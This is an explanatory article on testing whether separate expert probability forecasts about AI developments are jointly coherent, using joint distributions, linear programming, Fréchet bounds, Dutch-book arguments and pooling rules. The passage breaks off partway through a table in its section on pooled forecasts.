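# Checking whether separate expert forecasts about AI are jointly coherent

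## What separate forecasts have to agree on

Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly come as single probabilities. Researchers in one survey estimate the probability that machines will master some task by 2030, a forecasting website estimates the probability of a new law, and a third group estimates the risk of a serious accident. A set of forecasts is *coherent* if a single account of the future could give all of the events their stated probabilities. Each forecast can look sensible by itself even when the set is incoherent. Coherence is a concept from probability theory that applies to forecasts of anything, but it matters particularly for AI because most of the events people ask about are related.

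An *event* is something that will either happen or not, described precisely enough to tell which. Its *marginal probability* is the probability that it happens, without assuming anything about other events. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event assuming another occurs, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if a certain party wins the next election. A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes for all the events, and these probabilities sum to one. Two events have four combinations, and ten have 1,024.

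Anyone who has the joint distribution can work out the rest. The marginal probability of rain is the total for all the combinations in which it rains. The conditional probability of B if A occurs is the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of A:

P(B if A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues define a set of forecasts as coherent if and only if a joint distribution implies them. The forecasts can cover both basic events and complex ones, which are built from basic events using "and", "or" and "not". The joint distribution has to exist, but the forecaster need not have it in mind.

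### How forecasters give their numbers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey covered 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, but each respondent saw only four, so each task drew around 250 estimates. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it sent most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents so that it could include more questions. This does little harm to the results for any one question, because a random subset can represent the whole group, but it matters more when comparing answers to two questions. If the survey drew each person's four tasks independently at random, only about twenty people answered any given pair of tasks.

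The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead surveys the same panel about once a month, each time on a new theme. In November and December 2025, it asked about AI research and development for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It asked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence in a later wave, covered in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked about AI-caused harm and government restrictions in May and June 2026, for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Because AI changes quickly, it matters that the panel's forecasts of closely related events can be half a year apart.

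Forecasting platforms are looser still. On Metaculus, members choose which questions to answer, and the site publishes the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In June 2026, a Metaculus question on the nationalisation of AI companies had 3 forecasters, while one on the date of the first general AI system had about 1,900. Even when the site groups related questions on one page and only one of the outcomes can happen, it does not force the medians to sum to 100%. In a prediction market, by contrast, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.

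Conditional questions are rarer everywhere. Metaculus offers them as conditional pairs, which ask for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. The site later annuls the branch whose condition was not met. One pair, which drew 15 forecasters, asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, depending on whether three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities before 2026. The forecast was May 2030 if they did and April 2028 if they did not. The labs did not, so the May 2030 forecast will never be scored. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), markets have been slow to offer conditional questions partly because they must refund everyone when the condition fails and partly because sports betting brings in more customers. Some researchers do ask experts directly. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot survey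 in which 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) predicted the pace of progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions.

### Three forecasts, and then a fourth

Suppose a panel of experts gives probabilities for three events, all by the end of 2030:

- **M**: AI does most AI research (40%).
- **L**: a binding licensing law covers frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models (30%).
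- **I**: AI causes an incident that costs at least $10 billion (20%).

The percentages are illustrative, but experts have answered similar questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031, though a product of medians is only a rough guide to what any one expert believes.

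The same panel gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, American, British or EU authorities will have held back or limited an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. That is a much weaker event than L. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension, because the question covers only first public releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

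The figures of 40%, 30% and 20% are coherent, and finding one joint distribution that produces them is enough to prove it. The easiest to find is one where the events are independent, so that the occurrence of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The probability of each combination is then the product of the probabilities that each event does or doesn't occur, as the combination specifies. For all three events occurring together, this is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%. The table gives the probabilities of all the combinations, next to those from a second joint distribution in which the events tend to occur together.

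| Outcome | Independent events | Linked events |
|---|---|---|
| M, L and I | 2.4% | 10% |
| M and L, no I | 9.6% | 8% |
| M and I, no L | 5.6% | 6% |
| M only | 22.4% | 16% |
| L and I, no M | 3.6% | 2% |
| L only | 14.4% | 10% |
| I only | 8.4% | 2% |
| None of them | 33.6% | 46% |

Both columns sum to 100%, and in each the rows with M add up to 40%, those with L to 30% and those with I to 20%. Either column would work as proof, and using the first does not commit anyone to the view that the events are independent.

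Suppose the panel is also asked how likely I is if M happens, and it answers 60%. Since M has a 40% chance, the chance that both happen must be 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. But the panel gave I only a 20% chance in total, with or without M. The chance of both automated research and an incident cannot be higher than the chance of an incident overall, so no joint distribution fits the four answers.

Given its other numbers, the panel could have answered 50% at most. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer is wrong, since a lower probability for M or a higher one for I would also remove the conflict. If the panel bet at 24% on M and I together and at 20% on I, some set of bets at those odds would lose money whatever happens, by the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

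### Where a contradiction can arise

The first three answers could not have contradicted each other, whatever probabilities the panel had given. M, L and I are *logically independent*, meaning any of them can happen with or without the others, so all eight combinations are possible. This condition is weaker than the probabilistic independence in the table's first column, and linked events usually meet it. When it holds, multiplying the marginals always gives a valid joint distribution, and would have done so even if the panel had said 99%, 1% and 73%.

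Probabilities for different events can contradict each other only if some of the events are logically related, so that certain combinations cannot happen, or if somebody has also asked a conditional or joint question. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) illustrates this with weather. The probability of "warm or rainy" has to equal that of "warm" plus that of "rainy" minus that of "warm and rainy", so any three of these numbers determine the fourth. This constraint applies even if the questionnaire leaves out "warm or rainy". A forecaster who gives 70% to warm, 60% to rainy and 20% to both is still incoherent, because the probability of "warm or rainy" would have to be 110%.

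Logical relations between AI forecasts are common and often go unmentioned. An event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, and a $100 billion incident is also a $10 billion incident. In the LEAP survey on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, once for catastrophes that AI causes and once for those from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 10% for AI-caused catastrophes by 2100 and 15% for those from any cause. The first figure cannot be higher than the second, because the second includes AI-caused catastrophes. The medians for AI-caused catastrophes also rise with the date, as they must, from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

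An analyst could avoid this problem by asking only about logically independent events and never about combinations. Predd and colleagues reject that as a general solution because it discards what experts know about how events are related. One of their examples is a geopolitical expert who can estimate both the chance of a terror attack in a particular city and the chance of one in any city. In the AI example, the panel's fourth answer created the contradiction, but it is also the only answer that gives any information about how automated research and accidents are connected.

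### Impossible, implausible and inaccurate numbers

The 60% answer makes the panel's set *impossible*, which anyone can see without knowing anything about AI. If the panel lowers the answer to 50%, M and I together get exactly 20%, which is the whole probability of I. The set is then coherent, but it leaves no probability for an incident without M, so the panel has in effect ruled out a $10 billion AI incident unless AI is doing most AI research. That is *implausible* because the LEAP forecasters who considered major AI harm most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and neither obviously requires automated research.

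Strict independence looks implausible too. The median expert in that survey put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone with that view would probably expect M to change the odds of a $10 billion incident. But this is a judgement about the world, and someone with different views on AI risk could reject it without breaking any rule of probability.

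Forecasts can also be coherent and seem plausible to most experts at the time, yet be inaccurate. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Those two forecasts are consistent with each other. But soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise like this is weak evidence against a forecaster, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander complains that forecasts of AI progress have missed in the same direction every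 year.

Judging accuracy properly takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 milestones from an earlier AI Impacts survey and judged that 10 had happened, while the experts' forecasts implied about 9. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.19, where zero is perfect and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. The shuffled set would be about as coherent as the original, since few of those milestones logically entail one another, but shuffling removed the experts' knowledge of which tasks would come first.

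### Why a planner needs the joint distribution

The 30% forecast is enough for someone who only wants to know how likely a licensing law is, but planners usually need to know how likely events are in combination. For example, a ministry might have to decide how much to set aside for a large AI incident in a world where AI does most AI research, which it thinks would be harder to contain. It needs the probability of M and I together, which is 8% in the table's first column and 16% in the second. The three marginals alone allow anything from zero to 20%. They also allow the chance that none of the three events happens to be anywhere between 10% and 60%. A planner who multiplies the published marginals is assuming the first column, perhaps without realising that the marginals allow other values.

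Two experts can agree on every marginal probability and still give this planner opposite advice. *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs*, which introduced the paired format to forecasters, gives the example of Bing's market share and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. People may make the same forecasts for both but have very different ideas of how one affects the other. Asking for conditional probabilities reveals that disagreement, so other forecasters can debate it.

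Even the full joint distribution doesn't show what causes what. In the table's second column, an incident has a 40% chance if the licensing law exists and about an 11% chance if it does not. This is probably because incidents lead to laws, though the law could also cause incidents. Alexander describes the same problem with elections, where a bad economy may bring a party to power and then persist, so that the party looks responsible for it. The remedy there is to add the earlier state of the economy as a variable. For the licensing law, the planner would want to add whether a serious incident came first, which raises the number of combinations from eight to sixteen.

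## Testing whether any joint distribution fits the numbers

Simple multiplication showed that the panel's 60% answer was impossible. In a longer questionnaire, a contradiction may involve five or six answers at once, and a reader is unlikely to spot it. A computer can test forecasts about any finite set of events. The analyst treats the probability of each combination of outcomes as an unknown and writes every forecast as an equation, and the computer looks for probabilities that satisfy all the equations. Any solution is a joint distribution that produces the forecasts, so the forecasts are coherent. If there is no solution, they are incoherent.

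The logician George Boole posed a version of this problem in 1854. According to Finger's *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson brought it to artificial intelligence researchers in 1986, in roughly the form below.

### Turning forecasts into equations

The panel's three events are that AI does most AI research (M), a licensing law covers frontier training (L), and AI causes a $10 billion incident (I). Each can happen or not, which gives eight combinations. The analyst removes any impossible combinations, though there are none here, and assigns the rest unknown probabilities x₁ to x₈, which must be nonnegative and sum to one.

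Each forecast is then a sum of some of the unknowns, and the table shows which ones. A 1 means the event in that column happens in that combination.

| Combination | Probability | M | L | I | M and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, L and I | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M and L, no I | x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M and I, no L | x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M only | x₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L and I, no M | x₅ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
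| L only | x₆ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I only | x₇ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None of them | x₈ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Panel's figure** | | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The last column comes from the conditional forecast, which gives A a probability c if B occurs and so requires P(A and B) = c · P(B). Both probabilities are sums of unknowns and c is a known number, so the equation is linear, meaning it never multiplies one unknown by another. It stays linear even if nobody has forecast B. For the panel's answer, the right-hand side is 0.24, as before.

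Reading down the columns gives the equations:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0.40
- x₁ + x₂ + x₅ + x₆ = 0.30
- x₁ + x₃ + x₅ + x₇ = 0.20
- x₁ + x₃ = 0.24
- x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ = 1

Finding non-negative numbers that satisfy a list of equations like this is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that free software solves. This one is easy to solve by hand. Subtracting the fourth equation from the third leaves x₅ + x₇ = −0.04, but neither number can be negative, so no solution exists. If the panel lowers its conditional answer to 50%, the fourth equation becomes x₁ + x₃ = 0.20, and there are solutions. One of them sets x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₆ to 10% each, x₈ to 50%, and x₅ and x₇ to zero.

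If nobody has forecast the condition B in a conditional forecast, the program can satisfy P(A and B) = c · P(B) by setting P(B) to zero, since both sides are then zero. The forecasts then pass only because the solution treats B as impossible. To prevent this, the analyst can require P(B) to be at least some small positive number.

Rounding matters more in practice. Linear programs accept inequalities as well as equations, so the analyst can enter a range for each answer. If the panel rounds to the nearest five points, its 40% for M could mean 37.5%, its 60% for I given M could mean 57.5%, and its 20% for I could mean 22.5%. The chance of M and I together could then be as low as 21.6%, which is below 22.5%, so there is no contradiction. If the panel rounds to the nearest whole point, the chance of M and I together is at least about 23.5%, but the chance of I is at most 20.5%, so the contradiction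 remains. What follows treats the numbers as exact, but a four-point conflict between rounded answers is weak evidence of confusion.

The same program can also take a question nobody asked and find the highest and lowest values consistent with the forecasts. This gives the range from 10% to 60% for the chance that none of the three events happens. A wide range suggests that the question is worth asking.

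### The polytope of coherent forecasts

Each row of the table describes one *possible world*. Someone certain of the future would forecast the ones and zeros in a single row. An uncertain forecaster spreads probability over several rows, and the resulting forecasts are the average of those rows, weighted by x₁ to x₈. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* (Szabó, 2007) sets out the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky's theorem that forecasts for single events and pairs of events are coherent if and only if they are weighted averages of this kind.

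The set of all weighted averages of some points is a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or pyramid. Here, the polytope's corners are the possible worlds. A set of forecasts is a single point with one coordinate for each forecast, and the forecasts are coherent if that point lies inside the polytope or on its surface.

With only three forecasts, for M, for I and for both, we can draw the set of coherent forecasts. It is a tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* illustrates it with a weather example. The panel's answers give the point (0.40, 0.20, 0.24), which is slightly outside one of the faces. Lowering the conditional answer to 50% moves the point to (0.40, 0.20, 0.20), which is on that face, where an incident without M has zero probability. Methods for repairing incoherent forecasts also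 use the distance from an outside point to the tetrahedron.

The tetrahedron's four faces are the rules for any two events. To derive them, let a and b be the probabilities of A and B, and let c be the probability that both happen. Then A happens alone with probability a − c, B happens alone with probability b − c, and neither happens with probability 1 − a − b + c. None of these can be negative, and neither can c, so

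max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the *Fréchet bounds*, although they are already implicit in Boole's work. Any value between them is possible. The lower bound constrains forecasts of likely events. Someone who gives 80% to one event and 70% to another has to give at least 50% to both happening. For unlikely events, the upper bound can be far above the probability under independence. Two disasters with a 1% chance each have a 0.01% chance of both happening if they are independent, but the marginals allow anything up to 1%.

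For more complicated sets of events, logical contradictions set limits on the probabilities. Boole called these limits "conditions of possible experience". *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) shows that if m statements cannot all be true, their probabilities cannot sum to more than m − 1. This is because the sum of the probabilities is the average number of true statements, and at most m − 1 of them are true in any possible world. "M and I both happen" and "I does not happen" contradict each other, so their probabilities can sum to at most 100%, but the panel's figures of 24% and 80% add up to 104%.

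More generally, if at most K of the statements can be true together, their probabilities sum to at most K. Finger gives an example from medicine. A doctor thinks that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and the data show each gene in 60% of patients. Each gene is therefore missing from 40% of patients. Under the doctor's hypothesis, no patient lacks more than one gene, so the three figures of 40% should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 120%, so either the hypothesis or the data must be wrong.

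### When every pair is fine and the whole is not

Forecasts can pass a check of every pair of questions and still be jointly incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 50% chance of releasing some kind of AI system by 2028, and gives each pair of companies a 10% chance of both doing so. Every pair passes, because the Fréchet bounds for two events at 50% allow a joint probability anywhere from zero to 50%. But together the forecasts imply that the chance of at least one company releasing such a system is at least 120% (3 × 50% − 3 × 10%), so no joint distribution fits them.

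Now consider the chance that at least one company releases a system. Adding the three marginals gives 150%, but this counts the worlds with two releases twice, so it is necessary to subtract the pairs, which are 30% in total. That removes the worlds with three releases once too often, so their probability, t, has to go back in:

P(at least one) = 1.5 − 0.3 + t

The probability that at least one of the three events happens cannot exceed one, so t, the probability that all three happen, would have to be −20% or lower. No joint distribution fits these numbers, because a probability can't be negative. With marginals of 50%, the three pairwise probabilities must add up to at least 50%, for example 16.7% each.

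The rule that these numbers break is one of four that apply to three events and their pairs, in addition to the two-event bounds. Szabó lists them. The other three all have the same form:

P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ P(A)

That is, if A overlaps heavily with both B and C, then B and C must overlap with each other. Suppose the panel keeps its marginals of 40%, 30% and 20%, and forecasts 28% for M and L together, 18% for M and I, and 2% for L and I. Each pair is within its bounds. But the 28% and the 18% must both fit inside M's 40%, so they overlap by at least 6%, and the panel gave only 2%. This mistake seems easier to make than the one about the companies. An expert might think that automated research makes both laws and accidents much more likely, but be thinking of something else when answering the question about laws and accidents.

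In *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, Jha and Nechita (2024) calculated how often pairwise checks miss a contradiction in randomly chosen answers. They gave three events the same marginal probability and picked each pair's joint probability uniformly from the range that the two-event bounds allow. Only a third of the resulting sets were coherent when the marginals were 50%, and half were when the marginals were a third or less. Experts do not answer at random, so these figures do not estimate how often real panels fail, but they do show that the pairwise checks are much weaker than the full test.

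Pairwise checks are enough when the graph of forecasts has no closed loop. The graph has a dot for each event and a line between any two events that someone has forecast together. Without a loop, any forecasts that pass the pairwise checks are jointly coherent, and Jha and Nechita cite a proof that this guarantee holds only when there is no loop. For example, with forecasts for M and L and for M and I, one can build a joint distribution by starting from M and adding L and I, each with its own probability given M. This works because no forecast constrains how L and I go together. A third forecast, for L and I, would close a loop, so pairwise checks would no longer be enough.

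Nikolai Vorob'ev proved a more general theorem of this kind in 1962, for forecasts that cover overlapping groups of any size, and *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) derives it from a broader result. A survey designer could use the theorem to choose which combinations to ask about. Leaving out the question that closes a loop makes the answers easier to check, but it also removes a chance to catch a mistake.

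Much of this mathematics comes from quantum physics, where measurements on pairs of particles produce numbers that are, in Abramsky's phrase, "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". This can happen because physicists cannot make all the measurements in a single run, so each pair of measurements has its own sample. M, L and I, however, will all happen or fail to happen in the same future, so coherent forecasts of them must fit one joint distribution.

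### Milestones with dates

Most AI forecasts involve dates, which add logical relations. If one milestone implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second to have happened by any given year. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) calls this relation *nesting* and gives the example that a candidate who wins an election by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. According to the paper, forecasting systems built on language models commonly break even this rule because they usually answer each question separately. A survey that gives different questions to different people has the same weakness.

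Comparing median dates is not enough to check the rule. Here are some illustrative forecasts for AI doing most AI research and for AI doing all of it:

| Milestone | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| AI does all AI research | 10% | 45% | 75% |

The weaker milestone's probability passes 50% before 2035 and the stronger one's passes 50% after 2035, so the medians are in the right order. But in 2040 the stronger milestone has the higher probability, which is impossible. Some surveys instead ask for the year by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. At each of those percentages, the weaker milestone's year must then be no later than the stronger one's.

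For two milestones with forecasts only of this kind, a joint distribution fits the numbers exactly when they satisfy the ordering rule and no row falls from one date to the next. One such distribution comes from picking a percentage at random and reading off the date at which each milestone reaches it. Under the ordering rule, the weaker milestone reaches that percentage no later than the stronger one, so each pick gives a possible future. Together, the picks form a joint distribution with the forecast probabilities.

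Conditional questions require the full program again. It is best to divide the future into four periods rather than treat "by 2030", "by 2035" and "by 2040" as separate events. Each milestone then arrives by 2030, between 2030 and 2035, between 2035 and 2040, or not by 2040. Two milestones have sixteen pairs of periods. In six of these, the milestone for all of AI research arrives before the milestone for most of it, so the analyst deletes them, leaving ten unknowns. A forecaster who gives the weaker milestone 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2040 is also committed to a 50% chance that it arrives by 2040 if it has not arrived by 2030, because 30 of the remaining 60 percentage points fall between those dates. If the forecaster answers 30% when a survey asks that question directly, the program will find no solution.

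### Bets that lose whatever happens

Another way to show that forecasts are incoherent is to find a *sure-loss bet*, or Dutch book. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance should regard 20 cents as a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

Suppose the panel buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, priced at its own probabilities. A bettor buys a ticket on I from the panel for $0.20 and sells the panel a ticket on "M and I" for $0.24, gaining 4 cents. If there is no incident, neither ticket pays. If M and I both happen, the bettor collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on the other. If there is an incident without M, the bettor collects $1 and owes nothing. So the panel loses at least 4 cents in every case.

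The panel could object that it never quoted a price of 24 cents. It said 40% for M, and 60% for I if M happens. But the bettor can put the ticket together from those two prices:

1. Sell the panel a conditional ticket for 60 cents. It pays $1 if M and I both happen, and the panel gets its 60 cents back if M does not happen.
2. Sell the panel six-tenths of a ticket on M for 24 cents, which will cost the bettor 60 cents if M happens.

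If M fails, the bettor refunds the first 60 cents and keeps the 24. If M happens, the bettor keeps the first 60 cents but owes 60 on the second ticket, which again leaves 24. The bettor then pays out a dollar if I happens as well. These payoffs are the same as those from selling "M and I" for 24 cents.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a sure-loss bet exists exactly when the forecasts are incoherent. If some joint distribution fits the forecasts, then any set of bets priced at those forecasts has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so it cannot lose in every possible world. To prove that incoherent forecasts always allow a sure-loss bet, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* uses Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, either a list of linear equations has a solution in non-negative numbers, or the equations can be multiplied by constants and added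 to give an equation that no non-negative numbers satisfy.

Those constants specify the bets. In the panel's case, the impossible equation came from adding the equation for I and subtracting the one for "M and I", so the bettor buys I and sells "M and I". Linear-programming software can usually report the constants when it finds no solution, which shows the analyst which forecasts conflict. Here the constant for L is zero because the licensing law plays no part in the conflict.

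The theorem assumes a forecaster who will take either side of any bet at the stated price, with the bettor choosing the stakes. In a market, exploiting inconsistent prices this way is called arbitrage, and the margins traders charge and the fees they pay limit how much anyone can make from it. Experts who fill in a survey aren't betting, so for them the sure loss expresses the contradiction in dollars. The amount depends on the stakes, and with $1,000 tickets the panel would lose at least $40.

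### Large sets of questions

The number of combinations doubles with each new event. Twenty events have about a million combinations, which ordinary software can probably handle. The 39 tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues have about 550 billion, which is far too many to write out an unknown for each.

Finger explains that testing coherence is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Testing coherence is this hard because it includes ordinary logic as a special case. If every forecast is 100%, it means deciding whether a list of statements can all be true together, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Abramsky recounts Pitowsky's result that the problem is still NP-complete when the forecasts cover only single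 events and pairs.

Comparisons between different conditions make the problem harder, though most conditional forecasts do not. An expert might say that an incident is twice as likely if M happens as if L happens, without giving either probability. Unless the probabilities of M and L are fixed, the resulting equation multiplies unknowns together, and the linear test no longer applies. According to Finger, allowing such statements moves the problem into a class that computer scientists believe is even harder.

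However, these results describe the worst case, and there are several ways around them. The simplest is to split up the questions, since a large questionnaire often consists of a few small clusters. If no logical relation, joint forecast or conditional forecast connects two groups of events, the analyst can test the groups separately, because multiplying their joint distributions gives a joint distribution for everything. If the 39 tasks are logically independent and the survey asks only for marginals, no test is needed, because some joint distribution always fits them.

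Coherent forecasts always have a short proof of coherence, which helps with large clusters. If k forecasts are coherent, some joint distribution that produces them gives positive probability to at most k + 1 combinations. Fifty coherent forecasts about 39 tasks would need at most 51 of the 550 billion combinations. *Column generation* can search for them. Finger's version starts with a few combinations that reproduce the forecasts, some of which may be logically impossible. It then repeatedly uses a logic solver to find a possible combination that can reduce the total probability on the impossible ones. If that total falls to zero, the forecasts are coherent. If it stays above zero and no further combination can reduce it, they are incoherent. The number of rounds could in principle grow exponentially.

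Predd and colleagues use a weaker test that is much faster. They group each event with its negation, and each "A and B" with A and with B, so that no group has more than three forecasts, and require only that each group is coherent. One of their data sets had forecasts from 47 business students for 1,598 events, built from 30 basic events about share prices. Their program took about 10 seconds on a computer from the early 2000s, including the time to adjust the incoherent numbers, while the previous method took hours. If any group is incoherent, so is the whole set, but an incoherent set can still pass the test. In the example of the three companies, the 50% and 10% forecasts pass in every group of this kind. Larger groups would catch more contradictions but take longer to check.

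### When the logical links are in dispute

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows which combinations are impossible. This is usually clear for shares and election results but often unclear for AI milestones. Wrongly listing even one combination as impossible can make reasonable forecasts appear contradictory.

The ordering rule is hardest to apply to forecasts of "artificial general intelligence", because it can be unclear whether one milestone implies another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, covers forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, the full automation of labour, transformative AI, and Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" versions of general AI. The expected dates for these have all moved earlier, but by very different amounts. The full automation of labour may not imply strong general AI in Metaculus's sense,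 although it sounds as if it should. The Metaculus question depends on particular capability thresholds, some of which involve robotics, and machines could conceivably do every job before any single system had met all of them.

Laws can cause the same problem. A binding licensing law doesn't imply that a government will hold back or limit an AI system's first public release, which is what the Forecasting Research Institute's question covers. A government could license the training of frontier models, grant every application and never restrict a release. An expert who gave the law a higher probability than the restriction might expect this outcome. An analyst might wrongly enter the law as implying the restriction because the restriction sounds much easier to satisfy.

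Adding a link can only remove possible worlds, so it can only make the test stricter. It therefore makes sense to run the program first with the links that hold by definition, such as those between different dates for the same event, and then add the disputed ones. If the forecasts fail the first run, they contradict each other, unless rounding caused the failure. If they fail only after the disputed links are added, the expert has either made a mistake or read the questions differently from the analyst.

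The program can help to tell these apart. The analyst can allow a disputed combination and compute the lowest probability it can have given the forecasts. Suppose an expert gives 30% to the full automation of labour by 2045 and 25% to strong general AI by the same year. The expert must then give at least 5% to a world with the first and without the second. When asked to describe such a world, some experts will do so readily, and others will realise they want to change a number. If the survey has already closed, the analyst cannot ask and can only report that the forecasts conflict under one reading.

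Automated checks have mostly avoided this problem. Yuan and colleagues had a language model write related questions, such as a question's negation or a more general version of it, so that the links held by construction. They leave "soft" constraints, which hold only roughly, for future work. Survey designers can do something similar by writing the link into the question. If full automation of labour also counts as strong general AI under the question's rules, the implication holds by definition, but the question then differs slightly from the one Metaculus asked.

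## Conflicts that arise when forecasts are pooled or traded

Most published forecasts about AI are made by *pooling*, or combining several people's forecasts into one, and the result may match nobody's opinion. Pooled forecasts can fail the coherence test even when each person's forecasts are coherent, because pooling can produce numbers that no joint distribution fits.

Suppose three people each divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, exactly one of which will happen. The table lists their forecasts and then four ways of pooling them.

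| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Ben | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Chloe | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| **Median** | 30% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| **Mean** | 33% | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| **Geometric mean of the odds, question by question** | 29% | 39% | 21% | 90% |
| **Geometric mean of whole forecasts, rescaled** | 32% | 46% | 22% | 100% |

The medians sum to only 70%. Each person put 60% on a different outcome, so the median for each outcome was the higher of the other two forecasts. If the three had each been certain of a different outcome, all the medians would be zero. The total can also exceed 100%. Forecasts of (40, 40, 20), (40, 20, 40) and (20, 40, 40) have medians that sum to 120%.

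Repairing the answers before pooling would change nothing, because they are all coherent already. Scaling the medians up afterwards gives 43%, 43% and 14%, which sum to 100%, but the scaled median for rapid progress is still only about half its mean.

### What each pooling rule keeps

The mean of several coherent forecasts is also coherent, because coherent forecasts form a polytope and an average of points in a polytope is also in it. A weighted mean is coherent too, as long as each person has the same weight on every question. If an analyst gives an economist extra weight on the licensing law and an engineer extra weight on automated research, the pooled forecast may be incoherent.

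Some relations between coherent forecasts also hold between their medians. For a yes-or-no question, the median for "yes" and the median for "no" sum to 100%. If everyone gives "AI does all AI research" no more than "AI does most AI research", the medians are in that order too, so it was fair to check that the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AI-caused catastrophes was no higher than its median for catastrophes from any cause. If the same people answer both questions and the medians are in the wrong order, at least one person is incoherent. But when a question has three or more possible answers, medians that sum to 70% are not evidence that anyone is incoherent.

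Survey organisers like medians because one extreme answer can barely change them. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to answers near 0% or 100%. Applying it to each question in the table separately gives probabilities that sum to 90%. Applying the geometric mean to whole distributions and rescaling the result to 100% avoids this, but the result then depends on how finely the analyst divides the possible outcomes. For example, slow progress gets 32% when the panel considers three outcomes and 29% when it considers only "slow" and "not slow".

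### Independence and conditional forecasts

Averaging forecasts can also make two events look dependent when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts both consider automated research and a licensing law to be independent. One gives each event a probability of 80%, and therefore gives 64% to both happening. The other gives each event 20%, and therefore gives 4% to both. The averages are 50% for each event and 34% for both, but independence would require 25% for both.

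The link between M and the law makes sense for someone who trusts the two experts equally. If M happens, the expert who gave it 80% looks like the better judge, and that expert also expects the law. But a reader of the published means could easily conclude that the panel thinks automated research will lead to legislation.

Conditional forecasts can go wrong more badly. The illustrative panel's contradictory answers about M and a $10 billion incident (I) could be the means of two coherent experts:

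| | M | I | I if M happens | M and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 70% | 25% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Second expert | 10% | 15% | 95% | 9.5% |
| **Mean** | 40% | 20% | 60% | 13.5% |

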